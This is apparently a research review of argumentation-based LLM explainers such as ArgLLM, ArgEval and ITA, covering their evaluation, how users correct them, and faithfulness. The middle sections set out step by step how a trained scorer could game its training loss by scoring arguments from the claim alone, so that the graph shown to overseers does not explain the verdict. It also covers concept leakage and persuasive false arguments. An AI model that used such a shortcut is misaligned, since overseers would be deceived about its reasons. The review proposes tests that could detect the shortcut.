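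The label match is also a lenient measure. A score from 0.5 to 1 matches "recommended", one from 0.25 to 0.75 matches "maybe recommended", and one from 0 to 0.5 matches "not recommended". If the endpoints count, a system that gave every treatment 0.5 would match all 3,240 labels. Treatments in the neutral variants do get 0.5 when none of their arguments apply to the patient, so some of the matches may reflect a lack of arguments. NDCG is a useful check because it measures ranking, and identical scores don't rank the treatments. The adapted ArgLLM had a higher NDCG than the plain model in all eight of its variants, which favours using arguments and doesn't show up in the label match.

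The best ArgEval variant generated about a quarter as much text as the plain Qwen3-30B and processed about a seventh as much input. These totals include building the general graphs, but not the initial list of treatments, so the amount of text per patient would fall further with more patients.

### What one correction achieved

To test whether corrections carry over, Dejl and colleagues examined a moderately accurate ArgEval variant's output for one patient. With gpt-oss-20b, this variant matched 80.1 percent of the labels. It correctly recommended a shorter course of radiotherapy for the patient, but it ranked two unsuitable treatments, a longer course and surgery, above temozolomide, a suitable drug.

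The graph for the longer course of treatment already contained the right objection, that older patients usually do better with the shorter course, but four supporting arguments outweighed the two attacking ones. The researchers raised the scores of the attacking arguments and lowered those of the supporting ones until the treatment's score fell just below 0.5.

The error with surgery came from the model that extracted the patient's facts. The graph listed the right reasons against operating, but the model did not mark them as applying to a tumour in the thalamus, deep in the brain. The researchers rewrote the descriptions of two of the facts the model was meant to extract.

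After these changes, the label match over all 360 cases rose from 80.1 to 87.8 percent, about 250 more matching labels, and NDCG rose from 0.965 to 0.978. The plain model also matches 87.8 percent of labels. The corrected system matches about three more labels than the plain model, a difference of less than a tenth of a point, but it ranks the treatments better.

This is a striking improvement from examining one patient, and it is the best evidence so far that people can use these graphs in practice. But the researchers chose both the variant and the patient, and they know the system better than any clinician would. The artificial cases also repeat the same few features. A third have a tumour in the thalamus and half involve patients aged 75 or 85, so two well-chosen corrections could fix hundreds of labels. Errors in real records would probably be more varied.

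Only the radiotherapy correction changed the graph. The surgery correction clarified a language model's instructions, which the contestability properties don't cover. A user can also clarify a plain model's instructions, for instance by adding a sentence about tumours in the thalamus to its prompt. Without a comparison to a plain model corrected this way, we can't tell how much of the gain depended on the graph, although the graph did help the researchers find the source of each error.

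### Whether people can use the graphs

There is no known user study of ArgLLM, ITA or ArgEval. Freedman and colleagues (2024) leave human evaluation to future work, as do Dejl and colleagues for ArgEval. Nowak and colleagues plan to test whether argument maps help people spot deliberately inserted errors. The claims about contestability therefore rest on proofs and on corrections by the systems' own designers.

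In *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making*, Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2026) ask whether people can easily find and correct mistakes in such systems, and whether checking the arguments takes longer than doing the work alone. They also warn that the systems must convey how strong an argument is without making people rely on it too much. These concerns come from within the field, as three of the four researchers have worked on computational argumentation for years.

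The closest evidence comes from other kinds of argument graph. *GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied four professionals, from consulting, product development, law and immunology, using a system that extracts arguments from documents into an editable graph. The model can propose changes, but they take effect only if the user accepts them. The system has no formula for computing a verdict. Four people are also too few to measure how often users catch errors.

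The study is still relevant to base scores because its participants distinguished between the role a piece of evidence plays in an argument and the weight it deserves, which depended on its authority, credibility, recency and context. An ArgLLM graph combines these factors into one number. A lawyer who thinks a ruling is authoritative and out of date can lower its score, but the graph won't show the next reader why.

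People may also have trouble with the more basic task of identifying how arguments are linked. In *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation* (2017), people read dialogues and marked how the statements were connected. They had no great trouble seeing which statements were related, but they had more difficulty marking the type of link, which in an argument graph determines whether raising a score helps or hurts the claim. ArgLLM labels the links for its users, and its one-layer graphs are easy to follow, but a rebuttal to a rebuttal might confuse people.

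More encouragingly, Nowak and colleagues cite teaching studies in which argument maps improved students' comprehension and critical thinking. But those students were learning to analyse arguments, not deciding whether to accept a model's conclusion.

The largest gap in the evidence is whether people trust argument graphs too much. A graph with scores and a calculation may look more rigorous than a paragraph of reasoning, even when a language model guessed the scores. A useful experiment would show people correct and incorrect verdicts, some with argument graphs and some with chain-of-thought, and let them make changes. It would need to count both the errors people fix and the correct verdicts they spoil, because the formula recalculates the verdict in the same way whether an edit is right or wrong.

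## What stays hidden behind the arguments and scores

Anyone can recheck the final calculation in an argument system, but a neural network writes the arguments and sets the scores. ITA's trained scorer receives the claim along with each argument, so it could predict a verdict directly from the claim and set scores that produce it, regardless of the arguments. The system might then match the accuracy of direct prediction even though its arguments didn't explain its verdicts, so the match would not be evidence that a model can reason through arguments without losing accuracy.

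### How a scorer could bypass the arguments

When both sides have an argument, the scorer can fix the verdict using only the claim and the label that marks each argument as support or attack:

1. The scorer judges the claim from its own knowledge, as a direct model would.
2. If it judges the claim true, it gives 0.95 to anything labelled as support and 0.05 to anything labelled as an attack. With two arguments on each side, the claim ends at 0.95.
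3. If it judges the claim false, it reverses those scores, and the claim ends at 0.05.
4. If it judges the claim uncertain, it gives every argument 0.9. Each side's combined force is then between 0.9 and 1, so neither side can lead by more than 0.1.

Seeing only one argument at a time hardly limits this strategy. A single supporter scored 0.95 makes a claim True against up to 18 attackers scored 0.05 each. It fails only when one side has no arguments, because if a claim has no attackers, its final score can't fall below 0.5.

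The design allows this bypass, and the main training loss rewards it because the loss depends only on the claim's final strength. Nobody has shown that ITA's scorer uses the bypass. High scores for the arguments on the correct side wouldn't prove that it does, because a scorer that assessed the arguments carefully would also favour that side. Arguments for false claims usually contain a mistake or a weak link, and the scorer is prompted to judge whether each argument is accurate.

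ITA's writer could also convey a verdict through the number of arguments it gives each side. *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (2021) gives a similar example for systems in which one network selects part of a text and another classifies the text from that selection. The selector picks the first word of a text it judges positive and the first two words of a text it judges negative, so the classifier only has to count words.

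The baseline that scores every argument 0.5 uses only the number of arguments on each side, yet it comes within three points of the untrained pipeline on the TFU claims. An uneven count can be reasonable, since the writer should find fewer good arguments for a false claim. But most of the untrained pipeline's advantage over guessing comes from how many arguments the writer gives each side, and the graph doesn't show why it gives that many.

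*Hide&Seek* (2026) traces the first proofs of this kind of leakage to 2021 work on selectors and classifiers trained together. ITA trains its scorer first and then holds it fixed, so the writer and scorer can't develop a shared code, but the writer can still learn which arguments score well.

### Why the bypass is plausible

Language models tend to confuse the quality of an argument with the truth of its conclusion. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) tested ten models on 1,280 syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion. In one example, all canines are cats and all canines are dogs, so some dogs are cats. The conclusion is false but follows from the premises, so the correct answer is "valid".

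When Qwen3-14B answered directly, it correctly labelled as valid 97.3 percent of valid arguments with true conclusions but only 60.9 percent of those with false ones. On invalid arguments, it did 6.2 points better when the conclusion was false. The average of these two gaps, which the researchers call the content effect, was 21.3 points. It fell to 1.4 points when the model reasoned in writing first. ITA's scorer is a smaller model from the same family and outputs its number without writing anything, so it is closer to the direct condition.

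Bertolazzi and colleagues also found a likely cause inside the models. They defined a "plausibility" direction as the difference between a model's average internal activations for statements it judged true and for those it judged false. Adding this direction while the model judged an argument's validity could change its answer. A scorer trained on claim labels would therefore not have to learn the bypass from scratch.

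The comparison has limits, because whether a conclusion is true doesn't affect an argument's validity but has some bearing on its soundness. Some models show much less of this bias than others. In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025), 12 of 14 models did better when logic and intuition agreed, by as much as 46.9 points for a small Llama model but 1.4 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A stronger scorer might start with little bias and still acquire it in training.

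### The ranking and consistency tests

Freedman and colleagues ran two tests of whether the scores behave like assessments of arguments. In the first, they had GPT-5 reword arguments and measured how much the scores varied between versions. In the second, they had GPT-5 write 149 sets of four arguments, each ordered from strongest to weakest, and measured how well the scores reproduced that order. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for the same order, 0.8 when two neighbours in a set of four are swapped, and −1 for the reverse order.

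The table shows these results alongside accuracy on the TFU claims. The extra losses are the ranking and consistency losses. The variance and ranking columns are for scorers trained with DF-QuAD.

| Scorer | Variance between rewordings | Ranking agreement | TFU accuracy, DF-QuAD | TFU accuracy, quadratic energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted Qwen3-8B | 0.013 | 0.878 | 58.5% | – |
| Trained on Qwen3-8B's arguments | 0.007 | 0.525 | 58.8% | 56.8% |
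| The same, extra losses | 0.005 | 0.944 | 59.0% | 61.1% |
| Trained on GPT-5's arguments | 0.008 | 0.709 | 67.7% | 68.1% |
| The same, extra losses | 0.006 | 0.921 | 58.4% | 68.0% |

Training on verdicts alone made the scorers worse at ranking arguments, as bypassing the arguments would. A scorer that used only the claim would have no basis for ranking one supporting argument above another, so its agreement would be around zero. The two scorers' agreement is well above that, at 0.525 and 0.709, so they still respond to the content of the arguments.

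The bypass also doesn't explain why one scorer is more accurate than the other. The scorer trained on GPT-5's arguments is both more accurate and better at ranking arguments, but it should be worse at ranking them if its accuracy came from ignoring them. The scorer trained on Qwen3-8B's arguments lost much of its ranking ability and gained almost no accuracy on TFU.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that noise in the artificial rankings may explain part of the fall. Ranking by persuasiveness may explain another part, because training on claim labels favours arguments that tend to be on the correct side.

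The most suspicious result is that adding the extra losses to the GPT-5-trained scorer raised its ranking agreement from 0.709 to 0.921 but lowered its accuracy by 9.3 points. One explanation is that the scorer had been judging claims directly, and that having to distinguish between arguments on the same side interfered with this.

However, the same losses lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points under quadratic energy, so good ranking and good accuracy don't have to conflict. There are eight such comparisons across both formulas, both sets of training arguments and both test sets, and the other seven changes, including those on AVeriTeC, range from −1.9 to +5.6 points. Freedman and colleagues report no ranking results for the quadratic energy scorers, though, so the losses may not have improved their ranking as much.

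DF-QuAD may have caused the conflict. A scorer that spreads out its scores can't put every losing argument near zero, and DF-QuAD lets several modest scores add up to a strong attack. Suppose the supporters score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 and the attackers 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. The claim ends at 0.665 under DF-QuAD, just too low to count as True, but at 0.85 under quadratic energy. This explanation is untested, and the drop could also be an accident of one training run.

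High agreement after the extra training is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers built the ranking test the same way as the training rankings. The test used different claims, but a scorer could still do well by learning what GPT-5 treats as a strong argument. A test based on people's rankings might give a different result. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) gave models arguments that an earlier study of people had classified as strong or weak, and concluded that the models could not assess argument strength accurately.

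A more basic problem is that the ranking test compares only arguments on the same side of the same claim. Suppose a scorer classifies a claim as true and gives four supporting arguments 0.97, 0.87, 0.77 and 0.67, and four attacking arguments 0.33, 0.23, 0.13 and 0.03. The ranking is perfect, and the gaps are wide enough to satisfy the ranking loss. But even if the writer had produced only the weakest supporting argument and the strongest attacking one, the verdict would still be True, because the scorer's classification of the claim determines it and the arguments affect only the exact scores.

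The consistency test can't detect the bypass either. Rewording an argument doesn't change the claim, so a scorer that ignored the arguments would be perfectly consistent. Freedman and colleagues count the lower variance after training on verdicts as an improvement. It may be one, but the bypass would also lower the variance.

### Leakage in concept bottleneck models

Researchers have studied the same problem for longer in concept bottleneck models, which predict a label from scores for human-readable features. They call it leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines one form, task leakage, using mutual information. A concept leaks when

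I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

where C is the concept's true value, Ĉ is the model's score for it, and Y is the label. For example, whether a bird has a red wing says something about its species. If the model's "red wing" score says more about the species than the real colour does, the score must contain something besides wing colour.

In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) replaced the concepts in an image classifier with random strings of letters, and then with terms from Roman law. Accuracy on ImageNet100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, stayed above 85 percent in both cases. The model would still have displayed scores for its "concepts", and those scores would have determined the label, but the concepts' names were meaningless as descriptions of the photographs.

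This happened because the model turned image features into concept scores with one matrix and concept scores into labels with another, and multiplying two matrices gives a single matrix. The model had in effect learned an ordinary classifier that went straight from image to label. When Tapli and colleagues added a non-linear step to the part that computes the concept scores, irrelevant concepts lowered accuracy by roughly 25 points.

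ITA's scorer and formula are already non-linear, so this particular shortcut doesn't apply. Other remedies carry over only in part:

- Some models round each concept score to yes or no, as *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes, which leaves less room for hidden information. This would do little for true-or-false claims, because a single yes or no per argument is enough to convey the verdict.
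- *Improving ARDS Diagnosis Through Context-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) attributes leakage in a model that diagnoses a severe lung condition to missing concepts. Adding concepts raised accuracy from 69 to 79 percent. The equivalent for ITA would be a writer that puts more of what it knows into the arguments, so that the scorer has less reason to go around them.

Leakage is harder to measure in ITA than in these models because the usual measures compare a concept's score with its true value, and an argument has no true score. Even where the measures apply, they can mislead. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), one model had a task leakage of 0.0017 because it predicted the label from the image without using its concepts. A standard concept bottleneck had a task leakage of 0.0523.

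*In Defense of Information Leakage* also points out that closing such routes, so that a model can use only its concepts, can substantially reduce accuracy. If ITA's scorer gets some of its accuracy from judging claims directly, a version that had to rely on the arguments would be less accurate, and the accuracy lost by using explicit arguments would be larger than measured.

### Experiments that would settle the question

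The most direct test is to replace each claim's arguments with the same number from another claim on each side. A scorer that judges the claim directly would keep its accuracy, while one that uses the arguments should give the irrelevant ones low scores, making nearly every verdict Uncertain and reducing TFU accuracy to about a third. Because the scorer was not trained on irrelevant arguments, its scores might also be erratic, so it would help to include arguments from other claims on the same topic.

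Another option is to hide the claim from the scorer. If accuracy held up, the arguments must contain most of what the scorer needs. A drop would be harder to interpret, because the scorer might have been bypassing the arguments, or it might be unable to tell whether an argument is relevant to a claim it can't see. Han and colleagues score an argument and its link to the claim separately, which suggests a way around this problem. The model could judge whether the argument is true without seeing the claim, and see the claim only when it judges the link.

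Swapping the support and attack labels would be the most informative test. For a true claim whose supporter scored 0.9 and whose attacker scored 0.1, the test would switch the labels in both the scorer's prompt and the graph. The result would depend on what the scorer was using to assign its scores.

| What the scores depend on | Old supporter, now labelled attack | Old attacker, now labelled support | Claim's strength |
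|---|---|---|---|
| The claim and the label | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9, True |
| Whether the text does what the label says | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5, Uncertain |
| Whether the text is true, whatever its label | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1, False |

A real scorer would probably mix these, and the average change over several hundred claims would show the proportions. The experiment needs no retraining or new labels, and ITA's code, models and data are public.

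No known study has run any of these tests on a system that computes its verdict from generated arguments. Jin and colleagues come close with ARGORA, which deletes an argument from the graph and recalculates the verdict to measure the argument's influence. But the remaining scores don't change, so this measures how much a score contributed to the verdict, not how the model arrived at that score.

Similar tests have been run on other kinds of system. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) retrains models on concept labels taken from other images at random. A model that depends on the meaning of its concepts should then do no better than chance, and the paper's own model showed no sign of leakage. In *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026), a component matches written rationales to one of eight possible claims. Pairing the rationales with random claims reduced its accuracy to between 9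 and 17 percent, compared with 12.5 percent for chance. The paper presents this as confirmation that the component uses the rationales. However, the data were synthetic, and real arguments give a model more ways to guess.

Other experiments test whether a model's stated reasons affect its decision. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) studies models that decide whether patients qualify for a clinical trial. The researchers changed the records of patients whom a model had rejected so that the stated reasons no longer applied. The best of the ordinary language-model systems changed its decision in 65.0 percent of cases, and another did so in 48.9 percent. The paper's own system, VERDICT, derives each decision from its stated conditions, so the decision always matches them. Like ITA's guarantee, this one applies only after the inputs are in formal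 terms.

Additional arguments may not change the verdict of a judge who is free to ignore them. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compared full debates between models with debates that ended after the opening statements. The verdict was the same on 94.1 to 99.2 percent of questions, depending on the models. In an argument graph, a rebuttal with a high score always changes the strength of its target, but the scorer still determines whether the rebuttal gets a high score.

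### False arguments and missing ones

A scorer can take every argument into account and still misjudge them. ITA's writer generates arguments from memory and can state something false in confident language. The reader sees the argument and its score but has no source to check. Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that the arguments may be plausible but unsupported, and that fluent arguments can make a wrong verdict look more credible.

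Experiments with people suggest this is a danger. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), human judges explained their verdicts on debates about short stories. In 196 of these verdicts, one debater had used an argument designed to exploit a cognitive bias, and the judges sided with that debater 121 times (62 percent). The kind of reasoning they gave as the main basis for their verdicts did not protect them from the bias.

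Model judges have the same weakness. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) kept an image, a question and an answer fixed and varied only the explanation. Ordinary plausible explanations shifted the judges' decisions about as much as deliberate persuasion did. ITA prompts its writer for plausible arguments on both sides of every claim, so for most claims some of the requested arguments favour the wrong answer.

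Those arguments may even look better than the sound ones. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), a model acting as judge tended to prefer arguments that contradicted the writing model's beliefs, and rated them as clearer, more relevant and better supported. If ITA's scorer had the same preference, access to the claim would help counter it. Hiding the claim would close the bypass but could also make the scorer more likely to rate unsound arguments highly.

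Missing arguments are harder to notice because nothing in the graph shows that they are missing. Suppose the writer gives no attackers and three supporters that each score 0.7. The claim ends at 0.99, which looks almost certain. Including a good objection that scored 0.8 would have lowered the claim to 0.59, which is Uncertain. A user can add the objection and see the verdict change, but only if they already know about it.

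Freedman and colleagues propose retrieving evidence as future work. This would let readers check individual arguments against a source. It would help less with omissions, since a search can also miss the best objection. It also wouldn't stop a scorer from judging the claim directly.

Freedman and colleagues respond to these problems by promising only procedural faithfulness, and they acknowledge that the arguments may be incomplete or incorrect. This is a fair reply to anyone who expects the graph to be true, but it doesn't answer the bypass objection. The promise would hold even if the scores didn't depend on the text of the arguments, because the verdict would still follow from the scores.

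They also recommend presenting the arguments and scores as a model's own reasons, without implying that anyone has verified them, and checking the output against trusted evidence when the stakes are high. Such checks will catch some false arguments, but finding out whether an argument's wording affected its score requires changing the wording and rerunning the scorer.
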